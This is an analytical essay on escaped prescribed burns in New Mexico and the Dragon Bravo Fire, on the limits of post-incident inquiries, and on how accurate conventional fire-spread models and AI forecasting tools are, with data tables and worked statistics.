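The technical reviewer did not notice that they were missing. The reviewer praised parts of the plan, asked for no changes and recommended approval.

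Planners fill in the complexity analysis once before writing the plan and again afterwards, to show how much the plan has reduced each risk. In the second version, the ratings for safety and for the difficulty of controlling an escape both fell from high to moderate, partly because of the faulty crew calculation. The logistics rating also fell from high to moderate, without any new measure to justify it. In the first version, planners had warned that crews might need to bring in portable water tanks, but they left this out of the second. On the day of the burn, the small tanked vehicle used on the spot fires nearly ran out of water in mid-afternoon and was empty by 16:15.

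One entry on the form gave the clearing of the control lines as a reason to rate the risk lower, but that clearing produced the debris that burned hottest, set trees alight and sent embers over the line.

The final rating was moderate, which wrongly indicated to the ranger that the plan had reduced the risk. It also meant that the burn didn't need the most senior grade of burn boss. On paper, the burn had four checks (a planner, a technical reviewer, a risk form and an administrator), but they all relied on one number that nobody had recalculated.

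People were still misled by the number on the day of the burn. A state inmate crew of 14 had dropped out, and the burn boss and a senior fire officer discussed whether to go ahead without it. They decided they still had enough people, "almost double the required numbers", according to the burn boss's account in the U.S. Forest Service papers. There were 31 people on site, and the minimum was 18. Some of the 18 were supposed to be engine crews, but the road was too poor for the engines to reach much of the unit, so their crews worked on foot.

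This kind of failure would probably occur with AI advice too. It depended on how people passed a number from one form to the next, which would be the same if a machine-learning system had produced the number. An AI tool might make the problem worse if the technical reviewer had no simple way to repeat the calculation.

### The forecast was right about humidity

The prescription allowed burning only if relative humidity was at least 12 per cent. The crew lit the fire even though that morning's spot forecast gave an afternoon minimum of 9 to 13 per cent, a range mostly below the limit.

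People had this warning and did not act on it, though their decision is easier to understand than it looks. Humidity was about 30 per cent at 11:00, well within limits, and the crew planned to stop if conditions left the prescription. That plan can be sound if somebody is measuring humidity accurately. In the burn boss's account, the reasons for the choice were wind, recent moisture and light fuel, with no mention of humidity. Two days earlier, staff had emailed a regional meteorologist to ask about the wind, and the meteorologist replied that it would not spoil a solid burn window.

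A lookout took hourly readings with a Kestrel, a handheld electronic weather meter. Afterwards, the U.S. Forest Service reviewers used standard tables to recalculate the humidity from the lookout's recorded temperatures.

| Time | Kestrel humidity (%) | Recalculated humidity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 30 | 30 |
| 12:00 | 25 | 24 |
| 13:00 | 22 | 11 |
| 14:00 | 23 | 23 |
| 15:00 | 18 | 13 |
| 16:00 | 10 | 6 |

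Kestrel readings showed the burn going outside its prescription at 16:00, when the fire had already crossed the control line in several places. The recalculated figures show that it first went outside the prescription at 13:00, half an hour before the first spot fire. Stopping then would have left far less fire to control.

The recalculated column also has problems. The reviewers describe the Kestrel as reading nearly 10 points too moist, but the error in their table ranges from zero to 11 points, and the humidity in a forest is unlikely to go from 11 per cent to 23 and back to 13 in two hours. At least one of the recorded temperatures is probably wrong. Nobody had written down the dewpoint, although the plan required it, so the reviewers couldn't find the cause of the discrepancy, but they noted that one firing boss's observations were closer to the drier figures.

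The plan also required the crew to take readings every half hour once humidity got close to 12 per cent, and there is no record that anyone did. Criticising the crew for this is a little unfair, because the Kestrel did not show humidity near 12 per cent until 16:00. The faulty instrument kept the crew from knowing when to start the half-hourly readings, which were meant to catch dangerous conditions.

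One automatic weather station that suited the site was unavailable because it had not been maintained. Another, at Pecos, had been offline for several weeks that winter and stood on the far side of a mountain ridge, in a different microclimate. The reviewers considered it unrepresentative, though it recorded 6 per cent humidity that day. A later summary by the 100 Fires Project (2023) gave more weight to the nearby stations, noting that their readings indicated potential for severe burning.

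### The forecast was wrong about wind

Staff chose Unit 10 largely because the forecast was for a north-west wind, which would push fire away from private land and the wilderness. According to the burn boss's log, the wind was blowing up the canyon at the test fire, and the smoke drifted north-east for most of the day. The north-west wind appeared for a few minutes at around 13:00 and again later in the afternoon.

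The reviewers concluded that the crew had relied too heavily on forecast winds and should have expected the wind to shift in such broken terrain. This is a fairly clear case of excess trust, because the smoke was visible to everyone. It resembles automation bias, although the advice came from human forecasters using conventional models.

Yet members of the same crew told the reviewers that National Weather Service forecasts rarely match conditions at the site because of the terrain. They apparently distrusted forecasts in general but relied on this one. The review doesn't explain the contradiction. This is a guess, but their distrust may have made it easier to discount the unwelcome humidity forecast, while the wind forecast supported what they already wanted to do.

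Trusting the forecast less would therefore have helped the crew with the wind but done harm with humidity, where the forecast was closer to the truth than the lookout's handheld instrument. The local measurement was the main reason the crew missed the danger at Las Dispensas, although people who argue for human oversight often assume that local measurement will correct remote advice.

### What the crew could see

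The test fire should have been the best check on all of this. The plan required a representative spot, but the crew chose the top of a knob with light, patchy fuel, where they could easily put the fire out. They then carried fire downhill into the heavy debris. Even on the knob, single trees went up in flames wherever there was heavy wood beneath them. The burn boss recorded this and declared the test successful in the same log entry.

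On 3 April, just after rain and snow, staff measured the moisture of dead wood in a neighbouring unit and found it "well within prescription". By the afternoon of the burn, the moisture of the finest fuels had fallen from 8 per cent to 4, below the limit of 5. Needles on living trees had also dried. Between mid-March and 3 April, their moisture fell by 16 to 25 percentage points in four conifer species, which made it easier for fire to climb into the crowns. The plan told staff to sample the needles but set no moisture limit for them, so the burn boss had nothing to compare the readings with.

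The plan also mentioned the Energy Release Component, an index of how intensely a fire could burn, without saying what value should cause concern. Wildfire Today reported that it was 37 on the day, against an average of 23 and a record of 41 for that date.

On 5 April a firing boss and members of the hotshot crew, an elite firefighting team, discussed whether the debris near the line was too dense. Both before ignition and after the test fire, some staff felt that the dry conditions would make the burn difficult and more dangerous, but they accepted the assignment. The U.S. Forest Service reviewers do not say whether any of them told the burn boss about their doubts. This matters because a burn boss who hears an objection and overrules it needs different help from one who never hears it.

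Before the burn, district staff phoned and emailed homeowners, ranchers and officials, some of whom raised concerns about drought and wind. The staff member's note records assurances that the district was taking every precaution, but doesn't record anyone rechecking the plan.

The ignition authorisation includes a question for the administrator about whether anything has changed since the plan was approved, with drought as an example. According to the reviewers, staff cited recent snow on that form as an answer to the long-term drought, though the wet weather had lasted only a few days. The ranger had signed on 24 March, before that snow fell, and the reviewers don't explain the discrepancy.

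The district was also under pressure to catch up. A government shutdown, a court injunction over the Mexican spotted owl and the pandemic had held up work for much of the previous three years. The district had made Las Dispensas its priority burn for the year and had already missed the autumn. Each earlier cancellation, however sensible, had probably made it harder to cancel again. On 6 April a hotshot crew was available, smoke would disperse well and the forecast looked usable. District employees told the reviewers that they felt pressure to "accomplish the mission".

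Experience was no protection. The burn boss had run at least 12 burns since 2015, far too few to reveal a rare failure.

### The warning of 2018

The same project had already produced one declared wildfire. In autumn 2017 the district burned piles of cut wood there and counted on winter snow to stop the fire from creeping. The snow melted quickly, and fire spread away from the piles for weeks, though it stayed inside the project area. In January 2018 the district declared part of the fire a wildfire, mainly because ash might wash into the city's water.

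The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) reads much like the 2022 review. The burn was within prescription, and the qualified staff had followed the plan. The reviewers found that relying on snow instead of control lines had worked in earlier winters, which were normal or wet. Firefighters expected it to work again, although a La Niña weather pattern was bringing a warm, dry winter. An earlier pile burn in the same watershed had already become hard to control once its snow melted, and had started small fires on private land. The district had carried on as before after that near miss.

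A second inquiry, the Santa Fe National Forest's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire FLA* (2018), found poor communication between field crews and leaders, and disagreement over whether individual units needed control lines. It recommended that burn bosses, duty officers and line officers talk face to face about risk and strategy. In 2022 the reviewers repeated this recommendation almost word for word.

The district did learn from the failure of 2017, and the 2019 plan required continuous control lines around any piles burned under it. But the more general lesson was that a recent snowfall is poor evidence of moisture in a dry La Niña winter. That lesson applied again in April 2022, at the end of another such winter.

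### Did they follow the plan?

Before the review came out, the agency blamed "unexpected erratic winds" and said the forecast had been within the burn's parameters, as Source New Mexico's *U.S. Forest Service defends prescribed burn that caused Hermits Peak fire* reported. But according to the review, local staff should have expected the winds to shift, and the forecast humidity range went below the limit.

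Its headline finding is nonetheless that the crew followed the approved plan. In the foreword, then chief Randy Moore went further and wrote that employees had "followed all procedures and policies". The body of the U.S. Forest Service review lists several departures:

- Humidity was below the minimum for at least an hour.
- The test fire was in unrepresentative fuel.
- Nobody recorded dewpoints or moved to half-hourly readings.
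- The briefing checklist was blank, and not everyone present had signed it.
- The crew kept lighting after clear signs of high intensity.

That list makes Moore's sentence hard to defend. The milder claim that the crew believed they were following the plan is plausible, because for most of the day their instrument's readings indicated that they were.

Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham was much harsher. In the New Mexico Office of the Governor's statement *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (2022), she criticised officials for re-approving an old plan without considering drought, and said that apparently nobody had been held accountable. Her first criticism is well supported, but she overstated another when she said that the district had carried out the plan without any immediate weather data. The crew had a site forecast and hourly readings, but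 relied on the wrong source.

In one table, the reviewers checked the plan against national policy and found every part they rated consistent with it. They also marked eight of those parts, including the prescription, the fuel description and the crew calculation, as having contributed to the escape. A plan can satisfy every rule and still be wrong about the fire, because the rules mostly require that a section exist and cover certain points. This plan was also easy to comply with, because the prescription was written to give the burn boss as much flexibility as possible.

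### Would more modelling have helped?

The reviewers' many recommendations included a portable weather station for every district and written agreement from the firing and holding bosses that a test fire had succeeded. They also recommended requiring every burn plan to include spatial fire modelling, which uses maps of fuel and terrain instead of a few fuel models chosen by the planner. The agency later tightened its rules on who authorises ignition and when.

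Spatial modelling would very likely have caught the missing grass. The national fuel map already showed fuel model 2 across a large part of Unit 10, and software that reads the map doesn't depend on a planner remembering it. A spatial model could also have shown how fire would spread outside the unit, which the plan barely covered.

It is less likely to have caught the debris. The eight fuel models that the reviewers list from the burn area map do not include model 12. The reviewers inferred model 12 mainly from the contractor's instructions and staff accounts, although an appendix says the mapped data showed some outside the unit. A map built from old satellite data will often miss a contractor's recent work. Someone had to walk the unit with the plan in hand, and the reviewers advise reassessing fuel models every year or after any such change.

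Running CONTAIN would have revealed the crew shortage with almost no extra effort, since the planners already had the software. But even a correct run might have been too optimistic, because the training exercise uses CONTAIN to work out what it takes to stop a fire that crosses the line "in one location", and at 16:06 the burn boss was dealing with about a dozen.

The AI tool on the reviewers' list is a machine-learning version of the control-line maps described earlier, trained on fires from 2002 to 2021. The district's existing boundaries followed property lines instead of ridges and roads, and the tool could have helped it draw better ones. But it would have been little use on the morning of the burn, because it assumes hot, dry fire-season weather and does not use detailed weather from past fires. The reviewers warn that it can't give a precise probability of containment on a given day.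 It also assumes that what stopped fires over those twenty years will keep stopping them.

Using more models also requires people who understand them. Andrews (2014) warned that BehavePlus users had come to include people with neither fire experience nor formal training in fire modelling, and that proper use depends on knowing a model's limits and assumptions. The 2022 reviewers say that experts with this knowledge are few and becoming fewer. Requiring spatial modelling without more such experts could produce longer appendices that technical reviewers approve just as readily.

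The strongest reason for doubt is that the crew already had a good prediction and lit the fire anyway. The humidity forecast was specific to the site and less than three hours old at ignition, and its range of 9 to 13 per cent was mostly below the plan's stated minimum of 12. A flame-length map in an appendix would have been easier to overlook. Better modelling could have changed the plan in 2019, and perhaps the number of people on the hill. To change the decision that morning, somebody would have had to compare the forecast with the prescription and explain why the predicted humidity was acceptable.

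## Other escaped fires and what inquiries can show

In January 2022, in the same ranger district as Las Dispensas, a crew spent several days burning piles of cut wood in Gallinas Canyon, with varying amounts of snow on the ground. The piles smouldered out of sight for about three months. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center dates the declaration of the resulting wildfire, the Calf Canyon Fire, to 19 April. Three days later, it merged with the fire that had escaped from Las Dispensas.

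Calf Canyon is the clearest case of a burn that escaped long after it was lit, when it was too late to refuse it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast for the day of ignition would have been no guide to the wind in April. In its study of 43 Forest Service escapes, GAO lists among the causes that forecasters generally can't predict wind events accurately more than seven days ahead, and the Calf Canyon piles held heat for more than ten times that long.

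After ignition, the only decision left was whether the piles were out, and a pile under snow with no smoke looks much the same whether or not it is still burning. The error became visible when the fire spread. To find it earlier, someone would have had to return and check the piles for heat, by hand or with the kind of drone agencies already use to find hot spots.

Past escapes gave little hint of how bad this could get. GAO's list separates pile burns from broadcast burns, in which the crew lights a whole area and keeps the fire inside a boundary. Adding up the entries gives these figures for 2012 to 2021:

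| | Pile burns | Broadcast burns |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 16 | 27 |
| Median area burned outside the boundary | 36 acres | 424 acres |
| Largest area burned outside the boundary | 3,158 acres | 20,881 acres |
| Total area burned outside the boundary | 4,700 acres | 84,900 acres |
| Escapes that damaged structures | 1 | 5 |

Planners had rated 12 of the 43 burns as low in complexity, and all 12 were pile burns. A planner reading that list in 2021 could reasonably have treated an escaped pile burn as a minor event. A few months later, a pile burn became part of the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history.

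The Forest Service's main reform after 2022 was to require a fresh authorisation for each day of ignition. This does little to prevent a fire from escaping in its third month. In 2024 one region was drafting a proposal to relax the daily rule for pile burns. The change would probably reduce safety only a little if the region spent the time saved on checking old piles.

### What caused the 43 escapes

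GAO's analysts used the Forest Service's own review of each escape to sort the contributing factors into five groups: the burn plan, the weather forecast, the way the crew carried out the burn, staff and equipment, and pressure to get burning done. GAO gives examples but no counts, so readers can't tell what share of escapes involved a bad forecast. The examples concern conventional forecasts and fire models, not AI.

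Some of the bad advice came from bad inputs. Planners recorded the wrong vegetation or gave too little thought to drought, which made the predicted fire behaviour less accurate. In other cases the forecast was not specific to the site, or staff misread it.

GAO looked more closely at four escapes and interviewed officials from those forests. The only pile burn among them was Caples, in California's Eldorado National Forest, in 2019. The crew planned to burn 35 acres, and the fire burned 3,158 acres beyond that. Moisture readings taken before ignition had made the fuel seem wetter than it was. High winds then spread the fire, and two crews left for assignments elsewhere while it was still burning.

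In another burn, lit in an area of drought, staff also measured fuel moisture inaccurately, and the plan covered only a limited range of fuel types. Officials changed the order of ignition so that aircraft could light the fire and cover more ground, which meant changing the holding plan shortly before the burn. After these changes, staff raised concerns about going ahead, early enough for someone to act on them. But they felt pressure to meet the goals for the area, and the burn went ahead.

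The contingency plan also failed. The Forest Service had no agreement allowing it to use one of the resources named in the plan, and others arrived the next day instead of within an hour. A contingency crew can't make up for a wrong prediction if it is listed in the plan but unavailable when needed.

In both of these burns and at Las Dispensas, measurements taken on the ground overstated how wet the fuel or air was. An overseer therefore also needs a way to check the local readings, such as a second instrument.

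In one of the escapes, the wind was stronger than forecast, but several human decisions had made the burn more vulnerable to it. Officials had moved the ignition point from the bottom of a hill to the top to avoid a logging operation, so the wind may have carried embers down into unburned vegetation. An equipment fault also slowed the lighting and left more fuel unburned when the wind rose. Several crews then left to fight new wildfires. Nobody could have known that the forecast was wrong until the wind arrived, but officials could have reconsidered the hilltop ignition point before starting the burn.

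Another fire on the list stayed within the rock, snow and other natural barriers that the plan relied on to stop it. But it burned for weeks, and officials worried about smoke in a nearby community. They declared it a wildfire mainly so that they could order and pay for more firefighters and aircraft. Local officials also saw some good in the escaped pile burn, because a large wildfire slowed and changed direction when it reached the burned ground a few years later. The count of 43 therefore includes some outcomes that were much less bad than "escape" implies.

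The five largest escapes account for about three-quarters of the acres burned outside planned boundaries. Nineteen of the 43 escapes spread onto land that the Forest Service doesn't manage. Thirty caused reported damage, mostly to trees and other natural resources. Seven damaged things like fences and roads, and six damaged structures.

GAO's list gives the type of damage but not its dollar value, so readers have to judge cost from acreage, which is a poor guide. The largest escape burned 20,881 acres in North Carolina with no reported damage to structures, while one in Alabama burned 14 acres and damaged structures. An overseer estimating the loss from an escape should probably consider what lies downwind before considering how far the fire might run.

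### Dragon Bravo

Lightning started the Dragon Bravo Fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on 4 July 2025. It was not an escape in the sense used for prescribed burns, because nobody lit it on purpose. But managers had to choose a strategy using conventional forecasts and models, and unlike a burn boss they had several formal chances to change their minds.

The Dragon Bravo Fire burned about 145,500 acres and cost $141 million to suppress, according to the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026). The National Park Service's *Dragon Bravo Post-Fire Updates* (2026) puts the losses at 106 structures, including the historic Grand Canyon Lodge.

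Park Service staff first ran FSPro, the fire-probability model, and apparently got a chance of less than 0.2 per cent that the fire would reach the developed area. That figure comes from The Lookout's *NorCal Fire Effects and the Grand Canyon Fiasco* (2025), an unofficial account that reproduced the map. FSPro bases its projections on past weather and fuel conditions over a chosen period, so an analyst has to take care when the current year is much drier than most of that period.

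Even a correct estimate of 0.2 per cent would not have been enough to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Multiplying it by the eventual suppression cost gives an expected cost of about $280,000, excluding damage to buildings. A manager might reasonably accept that risk in return for clearing fuel from a forest that needs fire. But somebody has to weigh the risk against the benefit, and it is tempting to skip that step when the probability looks so small.

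The park superintendent, who was also the agency administrator for the fire, was the person who could reject the advice. On 6 July the superintendent chose to "confine and contain" the fire, letting it burn as far as natural or built barriers. Decisions on 9 and 11 July kept that strategy without any documented reassessment of whether it could still work.

During those days the fire passed its planned containment features, crossed a road that managers had designated as a control line, and threw embers ahead. A second fire nearby forced visitors to leave the North Rim. Anyone at the road could see that the barriers were failing, whatever the first model run had predicted.

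In the decision record, managers had not fully included the developed area in the planning area or explicitly listed it as a priority to protect. A manager who trusted the record could therefore review the strategy three times without having to weigh the threat to the lodge.

On 11 July managers also completed a risk and complexity assessment, and its indicators suggested that the fire had outgrown local capacity. The fire stayed under a Type 3 team, a mid-sized organisation, until early on 14 July, after the lodge had burned. Managers failed to follow good advice here, rather than deferring to software. The reviewers complained that managers had not readily used the critical information and predictive tools available to them. If The Lookout's account is right, managers may have given too much weight to the first prediction and too little to later ones.

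### Competing explanations

Officials' and observers' descriptions of the strategy are hard to reconcile. The formal decisions called it confinement. The Lookout wrote that managers were using the fire "for resource benefits", which means letting it burn to improve the forest. Under the Fire Management Board's 2026 definitions, confinement is a form of suppression, but the Interior review lists "full suppression" and "confine and contain" as separate strategies. Two officials could therefore read the same orders and honestly disagree about whether the park was suppressing the fire. The reviewers also found that people inside the park used the terms inconsistently.

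The Park Service first defended its handling of the fire by blaming a sudden, extreme wind shift that far exceeded forecasts (Bryan, 2026, *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*, Associated Press). GearJunkie reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum instead blamed the Park Service in testimony to a House committee.

The Park Service reported sustained winds of 20 miles an hour and gusts of up to 40 on the evening of 12 July, in a release carried in HSToday's *National Park Update on Dragon Bravo Fire*. Testing the agency's claim about the winds means comparing those figures with that evening's forecast. But even a badly wrong forecast would explain only the fire's final run. According to Kaibab National Forest's *Dragon Bravo Fire Burned Area Summary* (2025), north-west winds from a passing weather front had already driven the fire across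 several containment features on 11 July, the day managers reaffirmed the strategy.

There may have been an even earlier warning on 6 July, the day the superintendent chose confinement. *Governor Katie Hobbs Renews Calls For Investigation After New Reporting*, from the Arizona Governor's Office, cites reports that the heat, low humidity and strong wind that day matched conditions the park's own fire plan warned about. KNAU's *Arizona Republic report alleges mismanagement of Dragon Bravo Fire* (2025) reports that the Arizona Republic alleged officials did not follow parts of the plan, and that the park did not respond when asked about it.

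Hobbs called for an investigation on 13 July 2025, and Burgum later promised one. The Interior Department published the review in November 2026. The reviewers accept that drought and extreme fire behaviour contributed, but conclude that "the most consequential drivers were not environmental". They blame weak leadership, unclear authority and poor preparation in the Park Service, and describe many of the problems as "foreseeable, preventable". Bryan also pointed to a delay of several days in using fire retardant. Managers approved it only after the lodge and other buildings had burned.

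Two members of the review team then objected to the published text. They agree with its recommendations but say it contains unattributed changes, according to Firehouse's *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire* (2026), a reprint of an Arizona Daily Sun story. Nexo Causal's *Dois integrantes da equipe que investigou o incêndio Dragon Bravo* (2026), a Portuguese summary of the same story, gives more detail. They were the team's specialists in protecting buildings and in fighting wildfires. They say that after the team submitted its draft in February, someone removed a caveat from a conclusion about causes and added sentences blaming people at the park. They also say the review lacks evidence for the words "foreseeable", "preventable" and "not environmental". The Interior Department refused to publish their dissent with the review.

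By the time the review appeared, Interior had already moved authority over fires to its new Wildland Fire Service and told its crews to treat full suppression as the default. A finding that the Park Service had managed the fire badly supports both policies. That is a good reason to separate the sequence of events from the judgements about them, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. The timeline, which the dissenters accept, deserves the most weight. It is enough on its own to show that the strategy stayed the same while the fire crossed the lines meant to contain it.

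### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

Inquiries are very good at showing how a failure happened. They can recover the forecast, the plan and when each decision was made, and a single case can disprove the claim that a certain check always works. They are much weaker evidence about how often a warning sign leads to disaster, because they examine disasters and leave out the cases where the same sign appeared and no disaster followed.

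Looking only at escapes can make a warning sign seem more predictive than it is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose reviewers find a certain sign, such as doubts among the crew, in 90 per cent of escapes. It would look like an obvious warning that somebody should have heeded. But if the same sign is present on 20 per cent of burns that hold, then among the Forest Service's 50,000 burns, about 39 escapes and 10,000 successful burns would have had it. Only about one in 260 burns with the sign would have escaped.

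That is still useful, because the warning sign more than quadruples the usual risk, and a burn boss working above a town might well cancel because of it. But a reviewer and a burn boss can both accurately describe their experience of the sign and still disagree, because the reviewer sees it in nearly every escaped fire, while the burn boss sees it one morning in five and nearly always finishes without an escape.

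The same problem affects GAO's finding that drought was present for 18 of the 43 escapes, or 42 per cent. A drought burn was nearly three times as likely to escape as any other if crews lit 20 per cent of all burns in drought, but no more likely if they lit 42 per cent in drought. GAO also counted droughts that developed after ignition, which could not have informed the decision to light the fire.

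Complexity ratings have this weakness too. Only two of the 43 escapes came from burns that planners had rated high in complexity, while 29 came from burns rated moderate. This might mean that senior burn bosses and larger crews prevent escapes, that the Forest Service lights very few highly complex burns, or that planners rate difficult burns too low, as happened at Las Dispensas.

The Lookout describes the Grand Canyon's programme of letting fires burn as one of the most active among the West Coast national parks. Interior appointed a 16-person team to study Dragon Bravo, but not the fires that burned quietly and went out. If managers had similarly reassuring model runs for those fires, a disaster with a predicted probability of 0.2 per cent could be bad luck. To find out, somebody would need to collect the runs from all the fires and compare the predictions with the results.

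Hindsight also distorts inquiries, because reviewers know which facts turned out to matter. On the morning of a burn, the important reading is one of dozens, and most of the others are fine. Calling a failure "foreseeable" also leaves out how likely it was. A one-in-500 event is foreseeable in that someone could imagine it, but nobody can cancel every action that carries such a risk.

Hindsight probably distorts judgements of the first Dragon Bravo decision much more than judgements of later decisions. On 6 July the fire was small and miles from the lodge, and the modelled chance of it getting there was reportedly almost zero. By 11 July it had crossed its control line, and the managers' own assessment suggested they needed a larger team. A critic could think the strategy needed another look at that point without knowing what later happened to the lodge.

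Federal policy requires a review of every declared wildfire that begins as a prescribed fire, so agencies must investigate the smaller escapes as well as the famous ones. But GAO found that the reviews varied in format and content, and that what its analysts could identify depended on what each reviewer had written down. If one reviewer asks the crew about pressure and another doesn't, pressure will appear to be a cause of only one escape. The policy also doesn't require a review of a fire that nobody declares a wildfire.

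### Comparing escapes with burns that held

The best remedy is to study successful burns as carefully as escapes. For each escape, researchers would pick one or more burns that stayed contained, matched by region, season, burn type and complexity rating, and check whether the suspected warning sign was more common before the escapes. Epidemiologists use this design, called a matched case-control study, for rare diseases because it doesn't require following tens of thousands of people to find a few dozen cases.

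Suppose researchers matched each of GAO's 43 escapes to one successful burn and checked whether each burn's forecast fell partly outside the prescription. In most pairs, both burns might have had such a forecast, or neither, and those pairs wouldn't help estimate its effect. If in 15 pairs only the escaped burn had one, and in 5 pairs only the successful burn did, the estimate would be 15/5, meaning that such a forecast roughly triples the risk of escape.

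The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 1 to about 10, so ten years of Forest Service escapes would barely be enough to show that the forecast mattered. Matching four successful burns to each escape would give about 80 per cent of the precision possible with an unlimited number of successful burns. Beyond that, precision is limited mainly by the number of escapes, so agencies would do better to pool their cases or study fires that crossed the control line without becoming wildfires.

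When researchers match burns on a factor, they can't measure that factor's effect. If they pair every drought burn with another drought burn, the study can't show whether drought matters. Matching also can't supply data on the burns that people cancelled. Li and colleagues compared areas of California with more and less recorded burning, which is useful for planning but doesn't show which individual burns someone should have stopped.

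Much of the material for such a study should already exist, because federal burn bosses must get a forecast and complete a go/no-go checklist on the day of every burn, including those that don't escape. These documents are especially valuable because people wrote them before they knew the outcome. Researchers could give reviewers files from both kinds of burn, with the outcomes hidden, and ask which burns they would have stopped. If experienced reviewers can't pick out the escapes, an inquiry shouldn't criticise a burn boss for failing to foresee one.

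The checklists will not reveal everything that mattered at Las Dispensas, such as private doubts or unanswered radio calls. Investigators learn about those by interviewing people after something goes wrong. An agency could ask crews the same questions after a random sample of ordinary burns, ideally within a day or two. It would learn how often crews have doubts, find a faulty instrument or lose radio contact on burns that do not escape.

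This would be easier to set up for AI tools before agencies come to rely on them. Agencies would need to save the tool's advice, inputs and version number for every burn, including the thousands that no one will review. Without those records, investigators might later know what the tool advised before an escape but not how often it gave the same advice before burns that stayed contained.

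## How accurate fire models and AI forecasts are

Researchers test accuracy by comparing a whole set of predictions, good and bad, with what the fire or the weather did. These tests can show how often the advice is wrong, which inquiries can't do because they start from fires that escaped. The evidence on conventional fire models goes back decades, while the best evidence on AI is recent and mostly concerns weather.

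### Scoring a prediction

To predict how fast a fire will spread, an analyst enters data on the fuel, its moisture, the slope and the wind into a model. BehavePlus, FARSITE and most other American tools then calculate the speed with an equation that Richard Rothermel published in 1972, which compares the heat a fire gives off with the heat needed to ignite the fuel ahead of it. A simulator repeats the calculation across a map and draws the perimeter that the fire should reach by a given hour.

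Researchers usually score a fire's predicted speed by its percentage error, which is the gap between the predicted and observed speeds as a percentage of the observed speed. The mean of these errors over many fires ignores their direction, whereas bias shows whether a model tends to predict speeds that are too high or too low. If a model's large errors cancel out, it can have no bias and still be useless.

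Percentage error penalises a model less for underestimating a fire's speed than for overestimating it by the same factor. If a model predicts 10 metres a minute and the fire moves at 20, the error is 50 per cent. If the fire moves at 5, the error is 100 per cent. Underestimating is the mistake that lets a fire outrun its crew and escape, but a developer who tunes a model only to reduce percentage error will tend to get one that underestimates speed.

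For perimeters, a common measure is the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose a simulation correctly predicts 600 acres that burn, misses another 200 that burn, and marks 400 as burned that don't burn. The threat score is the correctly predicted area divided by the total of all three, which is 600/1,200, or 0.5. The simulation predicted 75 per cent of the area that burned, and 60 per cent of the area it marked did burn. An overseer needs those two percentages separately, because a miss can lead to the loss of houses, while a false alarm can lead to a false veto.

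A model can also have a low average error and still be badly wrong on a few days. Suppose two spread models are each used on 100 burn days, and the crew can hold the fire if the prediction is off by less than 50 per cent. Model A is off by 10 per cent on 98 days and underestimates the rate of spread by 80 per cent on the other two. Model B is off by 30 per cent every day. Model A's mean error is an outstanding 11.4 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Model B, but its crew loses two fires while Model B's crew loses none. A burn boss who used Model A on 12 burns would have a 78 per cent chance of never seeing one of its bad days, and would reasonably prefer it.

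### Tests against real fires

Cruz and Alexander (2013), in *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, collected 49 datasets, each comparing a conventional model's predictions with fires not used to build it. The datasets held 1,278 pairs of predicted and observed speeds of fire spread from four continents, and 30 of the 49 tested Rothermel's equation. The mean error of a dataset ranged from 20 to 310 per cent, and about half the datasets fell between 51 and 75 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the predictions came within 2.5 per cent of the observed speed.

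The models underestimated the fire's speed in 64 per cent of cases. In those cases their predictions were 49 per cent too low on average, so the real fire moved about twice as fast as predicted. The results were similar for the 182 prescribed fires in the collection.

The predictions were worse for logging debris. Cruz and Alexander ran Rothermel's equation with fuel model 12, the one missing from the Las Dispensas plan, against 44 experimental fires in cut debris. The equation predicted too slow a spread in about 37 of them. A planner who chooses the right fuel model may therefore still need a larger crew than the output implies.

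Even a correct prediction of a fire's speed is only an average over half an hour or so. In experimental shrubland fires, the fastest bursts ran at 1.8 to 5.9 times the average speed. Errors can also grow when one calculation is used in another. Linking Rothermel's equation to a separate model of when fire climbs into the tree crowns produced a fivefold under-prediction bias in the threshold for crowning, partly because of the choice of fuel model.

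The review does include an encouraging result for unfamiliar conditions. Two models built from field experiments did not become biased when tested on wildfires that spread much faster than any of the experimental fires, by a factor of about two in one case and nearly eight in the other. Their mean errors rose from 26 per cent to around 50 for one and from 35 to 54 for the other, but uncertainty about the actual weather and fuel probably explains much of the increase.

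Cruz and Alexander proposed an error of 35 per cent as a reasonable standard for research with accurate inputs, and eight of the 49 datasets met it. They excluded fires lit in strips, a common way to light a prescribed burn, because they wanted fires that spread like free-burning wildfires. The results therefore apply better to a fire that has escaped than to a prescribed burn still within its control lines.

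A burn boss never has perfect inputs, so models also need to be tested with the forecasts available on the day. In *An evaluation of wildland fire simulators used operationally in Australia*, Fox-Hughes, Bridge and colleagues (2024) tested four conventional simulators, some in several versions, on ten historical fires. They used the weather forecasts available at the time and allowed no tuning of the results. They then varied the inputs one at a time, running the automated simulators 201 times per fire.

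No simulator was clearly best, and ten fires were too few to show which one suits which conditions. The 2013 State Mine Fire in New South Wales gave the most useful result for an overseer. Every simulator tried on that fire predicted faster spread than occurred, and most also got the direction wrong. The researchers suspected that the errors came from the weather forecast, which used six-kilometre grid cells over rugged country. When they varied the wind direction within its normal forecast error, the predicted fires spread in a wide range of directions. The three simulators' agreement that the fire would run too far was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had all received the same weather forecast.

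*Performance of operational fire spread models in California* (Cardil and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample. It simulated 1,853 wildfires from 2019 to 2021 with Wildfire Analyst, a commercial system used by the state's fire agency. It then compared the simulated and observed average speeds of each fire over, at most, the first eight hours. The observations came from a federal programme that maps fire growth from satellites and drones, often every 15 minutes. The simulations combined conventional spread equations with a fuel map and estimates of moisture in living plants, both produced by machine learning.

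| Fuel | Mean error in speed |
|---|---|
| Shrub | 26% |
| Grass | 38% |
| Grass and shrub | 39% |
| Timber | about 67%, mostly too slow |
| All fires | 47% |

Cardil and colleagues concluded that the models are accurate enough for real-time use on new fires. This conclusion is fair for shrub and grass but hard to accept for timber. Several of the researchers, including Cardil, work for the company that sells the software, but the team reported its weaknesses plainly and noted that the simulations ran without the corrections an analyst would normally make. Custom fuel models cut the timber error to 37 per cent, although the team tuned and tested them on the same fires.

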